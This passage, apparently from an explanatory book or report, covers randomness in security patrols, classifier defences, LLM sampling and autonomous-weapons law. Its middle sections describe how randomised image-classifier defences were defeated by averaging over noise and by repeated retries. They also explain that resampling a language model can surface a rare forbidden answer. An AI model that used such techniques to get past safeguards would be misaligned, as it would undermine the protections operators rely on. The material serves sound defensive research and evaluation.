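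Operators may find randomness hard to accept even when they can see every schedule. One Coast Guard user noticed that PROTECT had never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test, and asked whether the program was faulty. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, the chance that none starts at a given hour is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8 percent. On average, almost two of the 24 hours will have no patrol starts. This user mistook randomness for a fault, whereas the volunteers in Schuff and colleagues' experiment had failed to notice that a program was random. Either mistake could lead an operator to override a schedule for no good reason.

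### Machines that draw at the last moment

An autonomous patrol robot does not need a schedule. It can store the probabilities and use them to draw its next move at each junction. This leaves no timetable to steal, but the operator can no longer see the day's route in advance.

Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, worked out how unpredictable such a machine can be while still doing its job. The operator writes the task in a formal language, with rules such as "never enter this region" or "visit the first region and then the second", and sets the probability with which the robot must meet them. An algorithm then finds the probabilities for each move that make the whole path as hard to predict as possible. The entropy of a path is

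H = Σ L(s) · ξ(s)

where L(s) is the entropy of the choice the robot makes in state s, and ξ(s) is the number of times it can be expected to pass through that state.

A robot that passes three junctions, each with two equally acceptable branches, has eight possible routes. If it tosses a fair coin at each junction, its path has 3 bits of entropy, and an observer has a one in eight chance of guessing the route. If a safety rule closes one branch at one junction, four routes and 2 bits of entropy remain. Any restriction that helps the operator predict the robot's behaviour may also help an opponent who knows about the restriction.

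For some tasks the entropy has no maximum, because a robot that may revisit places can always become less predictable by wandering for longer. The operator must then limit its time or energy. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) deals with tasks that never end, such as repeatedly returning to one region while avoiding another.

An operator who has these probabilities can calculate before launch how likely the robot is to complete its task and how often, on average, it will visit each place, but cannot know its route in advance. Not knowing the route may be acceptable for a robot that inspects fences, but it is a problem for a port that needs to keep other vehicles out of the robot's way.

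A robot also has to travel between places, which limits what randomness can achieve. John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026), in *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, measure a patrol by its worst case:

min P(the patrol gets from i to j within τ(j) steps)

The attacker sees the patrol at location i and chooses a target j, where an attack takes τ(j) steps. If four locations lie in a row and the patrol is at one end, it needs three steps to reach the other. A two-step attack at the far end will therefore always succeed, whatever probabilities the patrol uses to choose its moves.

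John and colleagues show that a patrol can reach intruders sooner if it remembers more than its current location. In their corridor of four places, the best patrol whose next move depends only on its location takes 4.2 steps on average to reach an intruder. A patrol that remembers its direction and sweeps from end to end takes 2.6, without changing each place's share of visits. The sweep is not random, so an intruder who learned the direction could time an attack, but other patrols with some memory still randomise their moves.

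An observer who sees only the robot's location may not realise that it has a memory, and so may underestimate how quickly it will return. The operator can read the memory and so can predict the next move better. Unlike the two-terminal guarantee, any benefit from this deception may disappear once the attacker learns how the robot works. An attacker can work out the direction of a sweep by watching two successive moves.

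Intruders need precise timing, so *Random Walks with Traversal Costs* (2026) treats variation in the time between visits as an advantage in a patrol. The same variation means that a place the robot visits every ten minutes on average may sometimes go half an hour without a visit. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) proposes a monitor that treats the robot's decision-making as a black box. It tracks whether the robot has observed every area recently enough and warns the operator when an area is about to go unobserved for too long. Like the monitors for learning aircraft controllers, it doesn't need to predict the next move, but unlike them it only raises an alarm.

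*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) points out that most methods for calculating random patrols require a lot of computation in advance, work for only one defender, and become invalid after any change to the environment. If someone blocks a corridor, for example, the robot needs new probabilities, and the operator has to update forecasts of how often it will visit each place.

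If the operator needs to know the route, the robot can choose all its moves at random before leaving and send them over a secure link. As at Los Angeles, the operator then knows the route in advance, but the route could leak. In the two-terminal example a leak doubles the expected loss, so an operator who doubts that the link is secure may prefer a robot that chooses each move at the last moment.

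### When both sides learn

ARMOR and PROTECT calculate their probabilities from estimates of what attackers want. The police could instead use a program that learns from experience and favours the patrols that have worked recently. Attackers may learn in the same way. After a few attacks on target A, the police guard A more, so the attacker turns to target B. The police follow, which leaves A exposed, and the attacker returns. Under a simple learning rule, the two sides keep circling around the best probabilities without settling on them.

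With three actions each, the result can be much harder to predict. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors. Each player uses the three moves with certain frequencies and adjusts them according to

rate of change of x(i) = x(i) × [payoff of move i − average payoff]

so a move that does better than the player's average becomes more frequent. The rule contains no randomness. It describes the limit in which each round changes the frequencies by a vanishingly small amount.

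A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. When ties scored 0, how often the simulated players chose each move varied in a regular, repeating pattern. Sato and colleagues then gave one player ε points for a tie and took ε points from the other. With this change, some starting points led to chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Of the five starting points they report in detail, three led to chaos when ε was 0.25, and four when it was 0.5.

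In the most chaotic case, the gap between two paths that started almost identically doubled about every 11 units of the model's time. Measuring the starting frequencies ten times more accurately would therefore extend a forecast by only about 37 units. Chaotic and regular paths also lie so close together that a forecaster with approximate measurements may not be able to tell which kind the players are on.

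A fixed random patrol chooses each option with a constant frequency. When two learners interact chaotically, these frequencies change, and after a while they become impossible to forecast, even for someone who knows both learning rules exactly. The long-run average payoff remains predictable, and Sato and colleagues report that it is the same as if both players had chosen the three moves with equal probability throughout. But payoffs swing more widely around that average, and an airport would care about those swings because a single successful attack matters more to it than a good average over many years.

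The result applies to two simple learners with perfect memory in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and other conditions can change it. *Coupled Replicator Equations* finds that learners who gradually forget may settle into repeating cycles, behave irregularly in bursts, or become chaotic. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) examines games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and finds that the range of conditions under which learning settles down shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

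Chaos can also leave learners worse off. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts Sato and colleagues' players, who lose nothing on average, with a large population of learners who share common resources and adjust in steps of fixed size. These learners persistently fail to coordinate and, even on average, do worse than they would at equilibrium.

No one seems to have shown that real police and smugglers behave like these models, and real attacks are too rare for either side to learn from them quickly. An airport can avoid learning from the attacker by keeping its patrol probabilities fixed between reviews. At the two terminals, an attacker who studies past patrols then can't raise the expected loss above 0.8. The police still have to recalculate the probabilities when traffic changes or a terminal closes, but if they also adjust them after every incident,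 they are learning from the attacker again.

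## Randomness in image classifiers and language models

Airport police randomise their patrols so that an attacker cannot plan around a fixed gap. Designers of image classifiers tried to use randomness in the same way, because an attacker can often change the label a classifier gives a photograph by altering the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

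Attackers usually find these changes by following a gradient, as training does, but they adjust the pixels to increase the model's error. This is easiest when the classifier stays the same between steps. If the classifier changes at random, a gradient calculated for one version may point the wrong way for the next.

### Random defences that failed

One defence of this kind randomly switched off some of the network's neurons each time it ran. Another enlarged each input image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. This allowed about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and the defence's designers thought it "computationally impossible" for an attacker to account for a large share of them.

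In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, through randomness or by other means. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The resizing defence had kept 32.8 percent accuracy against its designers' strongest attack, but its accuracy fell to zero under theirs, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. The defence that switched off neurons also fell to zero.

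The attacks on these two defences relied on averaging over the randomness. An attacker who knows the probabilities doesn't need to know the next draw, because a change that works on average will fool most versions of the classifier. The average stays the same from one draw to the next, so the attacker can optimise against it.

### When a random choice does help

Random patrols worked at the two terminals because no single attack could succeed against both possible patrols. But with the failed defences, one altered image could fool nearly every version of the classifier.

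*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) works out when picking one of two classifiers at random for each image makes a system harder to fool. In an invented example, an attacker can fool each classifier on 60 of 100 images. On 50 images the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. On ten more the attacker can fool only the first, and on another ten only the second. If the system picks each classifier half the time, the attacker succeeds half the time on each of these 70 images, so expected errors fall from 60 with either classifier alone to 35. If a single change to each of the 50 shared images could fool both classifiers, expected errors would be 60, the same as with one classifier.

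The two classifiers should also be about equally robust. When one is much weaker, using only the stronger one usually works better.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat the contest between attacker and classifier as a game, and prove that for any deterministic classifier, there is a randomised one that can outperform it. On a set of small photographs, their random mixture kept 55 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training, a common defence that trains a model on attacked images. The proof is compatible with the failures of 2018 because it shows that a good mixture exists, not that any added noise will produce one. The 55 percent figure is weaker evidence than the proof, since a later attack might lower it.

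The benefit of randomness depends on having an opponent, as in LaValle's result on patrols. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) finds that randomness does not improve average performance on ordinary data. It may help against an adversary who knows the algorithm and the probabilities but cannot see the random draw.

Randomness can also make a defence worse, because an attacker may be able to try again. If a random classifier catches a forbidden image 90 percent of the time, somebody who uploads the same image ten times will get it through at least once with probability

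1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

A deterministic classifier would give the same answer all ten times. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a randomized classifier the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

Lucas and colleagues also took three random defences and fixed the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws, so that the noise was identical every time. Two of the defences resisted attack about as well as before. The third, which adds noise to an image and then uses another model to clean it up, fell from 88 to 67 percent accuracy, but recovered fully when it alternated among just three fixed noise patterns. They conclude that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, but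 accept that it helps against attackers who can't inspect the model and have to learn about it by sending queries. Most of these results fit that conclusion, although the third defence did need some variation.

Designers can often keep the benefit of noise without giving each repeat attempt a new chance to succeed. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a designer can draw several random samples of noise once, store them, and use the majority answer they produce. With enough stored samples, this deterministic version is likely to perform nearly as well as the random one.

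When a classifier judges people, random answers can also mean that two applicants with identical files get different results. A lender might use randomness to stop applicants from adjusting their files to just clear a known threshold, and *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that randomised classifiers can be harder to game than fixed rules. According to the paper, existing regulations in some fields may restrict such systems.

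### Randomised smoothing: noise that steadies the answer

Randomised smoothing uses noise for almost the opposite purpose. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so that change tends to have little effect on the result.

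Suppose a classifier labels 80 percent of the noisy copies of a photograph "dog" and the rest "cat". A system that used only one copy would return "cat" one time in five. A system that took the majority label of 101 copies would return "cat" less than once in a billion runs. The result of smoothing depends on the average of many draws, which, as with the patrols, is much easier to predict than a single draw.

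It also provides a guarantee. If p(A) is the probability of the most common label and p(B) that of the runner-up, the smoothed answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the certified radius

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p(A)) − Φ⁻¹(p(B))]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p(A) = 0.8 and p(B) = 0.1, this gives

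R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) ≈ 0.53

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, with black as 0 and full brightness as 1. Within a radius of 0.53, an attacker could change a single pixel by about half its range, or 1,000 pixels by about 4 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, including ones not yet invented. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker over half a road sign, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

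In practice, the system has to estimate p(A) from the copies. If all n copies receive the same label, then p(A) is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9 percent confidence, by the same reasoning a medical manufacturer used to arrive at its 299 cases. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.75 for 100 unanimous copies and about 1.9 for 100,000, so a thousand times the computation increases the radius by a factor of about two and a half.

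Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for each picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer without a certificate needed 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the system declined to answer for 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1 percent. An attacker can also make the system decline to answer by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied.

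More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In 2019 the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 49 percent were both correctly classified and certified at that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 percent.

### Making certificates cheaper

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. The guarantee holds if the chosen level stays constant throughout the certified region, so they also smooth the program that chooses it. Their method improved performance on ImageNet over earlier methods by 8.6 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 17.1 percent at a radius of 1, but used about 60 percent more computation.

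Other recent work tries to reduce the number of copies. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of the noise mathematically from a single run of the network. This cut computation nearly tenfold in their main tests and up to 494-fold on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They argue that the formal guarantee survives, though the system now samples from an approximation of the noisy classifier instead of running the classifier itself.

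Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for fewer runs. Ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per image certified 70 percent of ImageNet pictures at the small radius of 0.14. A substitute test needed 51 runs and certified 56 percent. On average over future inputs, this test is guaranteed to approve an altered answer in no more than 5 percent of cases. That may suit a system with mostly honest users. But the average covers images as they normally arrive, so an attacker who can choose which pictures to alter may concentrate on those where the test is weakest.

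Even a full certificate from smoothing has a small probability of being wrong, usually kept below 0.1 percent. *LipNeXt* (2026) calls this unacceptable where security requires an absolute guarantee. It instead develops very large networks designed so that their output changes only gradually as the input changes, which can be certified without random draws. The total computation that smoothing requires is a stronger objection than its error rate. The objection to the error rate seems overstated because, when all the copies agree, reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies.

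Researchers have also begun to apply smoothing to language models. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a smoothed detector resisted attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed. This result is reassuring but limited, because the researchers designed the attacks against a different model. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that most defences for models that write text still carry no guarantee, and that the early certificates cover simple cases such as swapped characters. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) list certificates for a whole sequence of movements as an open problem for models that control robots.

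### Sampling and temperature

Most of the randomness in language models has nothing to do with defence. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

It then draws a token at random with these probabilities. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. (PROTECT uses the same formula for attackers who make mistakes, with λ in place of 1/T.)

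Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19 percent. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

Operators use sampling because always choosing the most likely token can make long texts dull and repetitive, and because users may want several different drafts. Sampling is poor protection because a user who wants a forbidden answer can ask again, like the person uploading the same image ten times.

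### How repetition turns rare outputs into likely ones

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1 percent, a user who asks once will almost certainly not see it. Over 1,000 independent draws, the probability that it appears at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

A service that handles a million such requests a day would produce, on average, about 1,000 harmful answers. An operator who wants less than a 5 percent chance of any harmful answers in 1,000 draws needs a rate below about 1 in 19,500 per draw.

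Testing easily misses such an answer, since a tester needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once.

The calculation assumes that every draw has the same probability. But a rate of 0.1 percent could also mean that one question in 1,000 always produces the harmful answer and the other 999 never do. In that case, repeating a single question would teach the tester nothing new. To cover both cases, a thorough test should include many different questions and repeat them.

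Setting the temperature to zero should remove most rare answers, but if the most likely answer to some question is harmful, everyone who asks that question will get it. Zero temperature should also make the model give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, but in practice it often doesn't.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that an open model, Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each text was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

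All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are true, so the substance varied less than the number 80 suggests. But every token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can lead to a very different text.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this kind of rounding difference can decide which one scores higher.

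The variation arose because servers process several people's requests together in a batch. The software divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel and might finish them in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result.

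Someone who knew every request on the server could in principle predict each answer exactly, but an individual user can't, so to them the answer varies as if by chance. This is the uncontrolled kind of randomness the GCSP warned about, because nobody chose the odds of 992 to 8, and they may change with the traffic.

The company fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new code, which the company had not yet fully optimised, took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method within weeks.

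The experiment used one question and one model, so it doesn't show how much answers vary in general. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences when researchers changed the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. An early rounding difference could change the reasoning that followed and whether the final answer was right.

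### Reproducing an incident

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, and an investigator wants to reproduce it. The investigator needs the exact version of the model, which may be hard to get if the supplier releases a new one every few hours, as Cursor does. The investigator also needs the full input, including the system prompt and any notes the software retrieved from memory, as well as the temperature and other sampling settings.

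If the temperature was above zero, the investigator also needs the random seed, which makes the software repeat the same sequence of draws. People often ask why a fixed seed isn't enough to get the same response twice (Willison, 2025). The seed fixes the draws but not the probabilities, which rounding can shift slightly. The investigator therefore also has to match the serving software, the type and number of chips, and, unless the software makes it irrelevant, the batch size.

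A company that rents a model over the internet usually controls few of these conditions, but it can keep a full record of outputs. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up only a few gigabytes. The record shows what the chatbot told a customer even if nobody can reproduce the answer. For an agent, the company also has to store the agent's actions and whatever its tools returned, because a web page that misled the agent may have changed since.

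A record of one answer doesn't show how likely the answer was. The investigator can estimate this by running the same input many times with the original model and settings, but without the original seed. If three of 1,000 runs give the dangerous advice, the true rate is probably between 0.06 and 0.9 percent.

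## Autonomous weapons and the duty to anticipate their effects

A commander has to judge a weapon before it strikes, unlike an investigator, who can rerun a chatbot after it has given dangerous advice. A weapon that moves at random or adapts to what it meets is harder for an enemy to counter, but its commander has a legal duty to foresee and limit the harm it may do to civilians. If the weapon makes its choices in flight, the commander usually can't review them in advance the way airport police can see each random patrol before it goes out.

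The duty to anticipate a weapon's effects comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Autonomous weapons make this difficult because the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this law, contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots, no firm commitment* (2026).

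A weapon's effects can be partly random and still foreseeable, as with artillery. If the misses follow a bell curve and half the shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, about 94 percent land within 100 metres. Nobody can predict exactly where the next shell will land, but a commander can check what lies within those distances. However, a person chooses the aim point for a shell, while an autonomous weapon selects its own from whatever its sensors detect.

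### A drone with a random route

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy mobile air-defence radars in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. It may attack only radars, only inside the area, at most twice, and for no more than an hour. Its recognition software does not change during the mission. In an hour it can search 40 of the area's 100 square kilometres, and it picks them at random. (To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every square is equally likely.)

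If the drone always flew the same route, an enemy gun on that route could fire at it on every mission. With random routes, a gun that covers one square can fire at it on only 40 percent of missions.

The commander can still calculate the expected harm. Suppose 20 civilian lorries in the area look rather like the radars, and tests have shown that the software mistakes such a lorry for a radar 1 percent of the time. The expected number of lorries the drone attacks by mistake is

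20 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.08

or about one in every 12 missions. If that is too many, halving the flight time would halve it. A fixed route past the same number of lorries would produce just as many mistakes.

The random route makes the duty to take precautions harder to meet, because the harm from an attack depends on where it happens. Suppose two of the squares contain crowded markets, where even a correct attack on a radar would kill too many bystanders. A fixed route can go around them, but a random one would cross at least one on 64 percent of missions. The commander therefore has to exclude both squares before launch. That leaves 98 squares, so the drone remains almost as unpredictable. An enemy who learns of the exclusion may park radars beside the markets, although the law forbids using civilians as shields.

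The length of the mission matters too. If a relief convoy crosses the area about once every ten hours, the chance that one arrives is roughly 10 percent during a one-hour mission and 91 percent during a 24-hour mission. By the end of the longer mission, what the commander knew at launch would be badly out of date, whether or not the route was random.

### A drone that revises what counts as a target

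Now give the same orders to a drone that can update its recognition software in flight. The enemy has begun to hide radars under tarpaulins. Several times the drone detects a radar signal close to a covered lorry, and it learns to treat covered lorries as radars. Its designers wanted it to adapt like this, because otherwise it would miss the disguised radars. But farmers cover their lorries as well. Suppose that halfway through the mission the chance of mistaking a civilian lorry for a radar rises from 1 to 15 percent. The expected number of mistaken attacks becomes

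20 × 0.2 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.64

which is eight times as many as before. (The limit of two attacks lowers this slightly.)

The commander could not have calculated the 15 percent figure before launch, because it depended on what the drone encountered on the way. An enemy who understood how the drone learns could raise the figure by leaving cheap transmitters next to civilian lorries.

The fixed limits still hold, so the drone attacks no more than twice, inside the area and within the hour. A monitor with a verified fallback, like those for aircraft, could enforce these limits, but it could not distinguish a farmer's lorry from a radar any better than the drone can. The commander knows the maximum number of attacks the drone can make, but no longer knows how likely each one is to hit a civilian. This makes it harder to fulfil the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets.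 The drone has also changed since it passed its tests.

In a safer design, learning could only make the drone more cautious. The drone would attack a target only if both the tested software and the revised software identified it as a radar. As long as the lorries resembled those in the tests, the rate of mistakes could not exceed the original 1 percent. But the drone would still miss radars under tarpaulins, the problem that learning was meant to fix.

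### The experts' text of December 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for these talks to 2013. In 2024 a group of governmental experts (GGE) began drafting elements of a possible new instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems.

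The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 records wording the group had provisionally agreed on. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the type of target beforehand, so the text covers both drones.

Paragraph 2 of its third part would prohibit the use of such a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Because the paragraph concerns effects, a commander who can't foresee the drone's route may still comply. Compliance also depends on the place, so the random-route drone might be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over a town full of similar-looking lorries. The commander must be able to both anticipate and limit the effects. The learning drone's maximum of two attacks limits its effects, but the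 commander still can't anticipate what it will identify as a radar.

Neither the paragraph nor IHL sets an acceptable rate of mistakes. Whether 0.08 lorries per mission is low enough depends on what the attack would achieve and what else the commander could do.

Under paragraph 7B, states should ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. States can do so by limiting the weapon's types of target, the duration and area of its mission, and the number of attacks it may make by itself. The random-route drone has all of these limits.

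Under paragraph 7C, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Taking a random route inside the authorised area doesn't change any mission parameter. The learning drone is a harder case, because the text doesn't define "mission parameters". Its maker could argue that the order to attack radars is the parameter, and that this order never changed. A critic could reply that the drone has in effect changed its type of target. The critic's reading seems better to me, since on the maker's reading a drone could learn to attack every vehicle it saw while still under orders to attack radars.

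Paragraph 2 of the fourth part fits the learning drone more closely. Under it, states should ensure that somebody reviews any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Learning to treat covered lorries as radars clearly affects identification, but the modification happens in flight, when nobody can review it.

The drone could not collect enough evidence for a review by itself either. It passes about eight of the 20 lorries on a typical mission. Even with a mistake rate of 15 percent, it has a 27 percent chance of classifying all eight correctly, so a mission without mistakes would be weak evidence that the new software is reliable. Eight lorries are also far fewer than the 300 or so cases a medical manufacturer needs, and the drone, unlike the manufacturer, has no correct answers to check its classifications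 against.

The practical way to comply is to retrain the drone periodically between missions, using what it has recorded. This gives the enemy at least a few days in which the tarpaulins work.

The December text would prohibit using weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit, but it says only that states "should" take the measures on learning and review. The group had agreed that no provision would be final until the whole text was.

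### The dispute over "significantly"

Observers soon raised concerns about the qualifier "significantly" in paragraph 7C because it allows a weapon to make smaller changes by itself. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that they did so at an online meeting on 28 January with the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The observers included campaign groups and states outside the Convention.

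The drafters probably need a word like this. Without one, a drone would need human approval to search for ten seconds longer than planned. But many changes that are insignificant alone can add up to a large one, as with Composer's releases. The December text doesn't specify whether to compare a weapon with the version that passed review, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, or only with the previous version.

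The same question came up over legal reviews. On 2 September 2026, Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about the term "substantial" (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026). In den Bosch circulated a revised draft the next morning that used "material" throughout. He considered words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026).

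"Material" does not seem much clearer. It may point to whether a change would affect the outcome of an attack, but somebody still has to decide how large an effect is enough. A numerical limit would be clearer, such as a maximum rise in mistakes on a fixed set of test images, but states with different weapons would find it hard to agree on one.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly afterwards, the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, but the adopted wording could not be obtained, so whether the learning clause survived has to be inferred from that week's speeches.

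The draft's limit on changing mission parameters probably survived. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch told the group that the draft's measures included assurances that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). On 4 September, hours before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye would hardly have needed to explain this if the limit had been removed.

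The speeches do not show whether the paragraph still mentions machine learning. Removing those words would make the rule less clear but not necessarily narrower, because the December text gave learning only as one example of how a weapon might modify its parameters. It is less certain whether a change in recognition counts as a change in parameters. Türkiye named navigation and self-protection as functions that a weapon may perform autonomously. The random-route drone fits that description well, but the learning drone does not obviously fit.

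Other changes that week affected predictability more directly. The July draft had required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft of 3 September dropped "explainable" and kept the rest, and Chile objected (United Nations, 2026). Traceability might let an investigator establish that the learning drone had updated its software after detecting signals beside lorries. Without explainability, the investigator might still not learn why it attacked a particular lorry.

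At the same meeting, a representative of Nottingham University proposed defining predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. Taken literally, this definition would be stricter than the December ban, because a commander can anticipate the random-route drone's effects but not all of its behaviour. A definition limited to effects would not rule out a manoeuvre that makes the drone harder to shoot down without making it more dangerous to civilians.

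The draft of 3 September also added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement. Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into a matter of preference in intense fighting. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, feared that states might read the control measures as optional. In den Bosch had also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Germany and several other states regretted the removal but did not block the text.

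### Existing law or new rules

States disagree mainly about whether existing law is enough. The ICRC thinks it is not. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that it wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict all others. In August, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft as a basis for negotiation. It singled out as essential the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and the requirements for testing and predictability.

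The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon might attack the bus after it has returned to ordinary use. A radar is much less likely to become a civilian object during a mission, so a commander's information about it stays accurate for longer. The December text asked for a limit to military objects, but the later draft left it out. This restriction would help more with the random-route drone than with the learning drone, which also has orders to attack only radars but no longer recognises them reliably.

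Russia sees no need for new prohibitions. In September its delegation told a preparatory meeting that existing law fully applied to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. It accepted human control as an important safeguard but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it, according to the United Nations transcript. Some weapons could reduce harm. A drone that mistakes 1 percent of lorries for radars may make fewer mistakes than a tired crew. But this argument supports using weapons that have passed demanding tests, and it doesn't apply to software that has changed since it was tested.

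The United States objected even to the phrase "human control". At the March session, it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The difference matters for the learning drone because a commander could judge in good faith before launch that the drone was ready, and then have no way to stop it from changing what it attacked. "Control" suggests that the commander can still limit what the weapon does after launch.

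Türkiye joined the consensus in September but did not want the text to lead to a treaty. It stated that the elements created no new obligations, and that references to human control did not require anyone to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use. The second point is reasonable for the random-route drone, since fixed limits can provide much of the control that an operator would by watching every turn. Türkiye also insisted that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Without these, other states would find it hard to check whether a weapon could relearn its targets.

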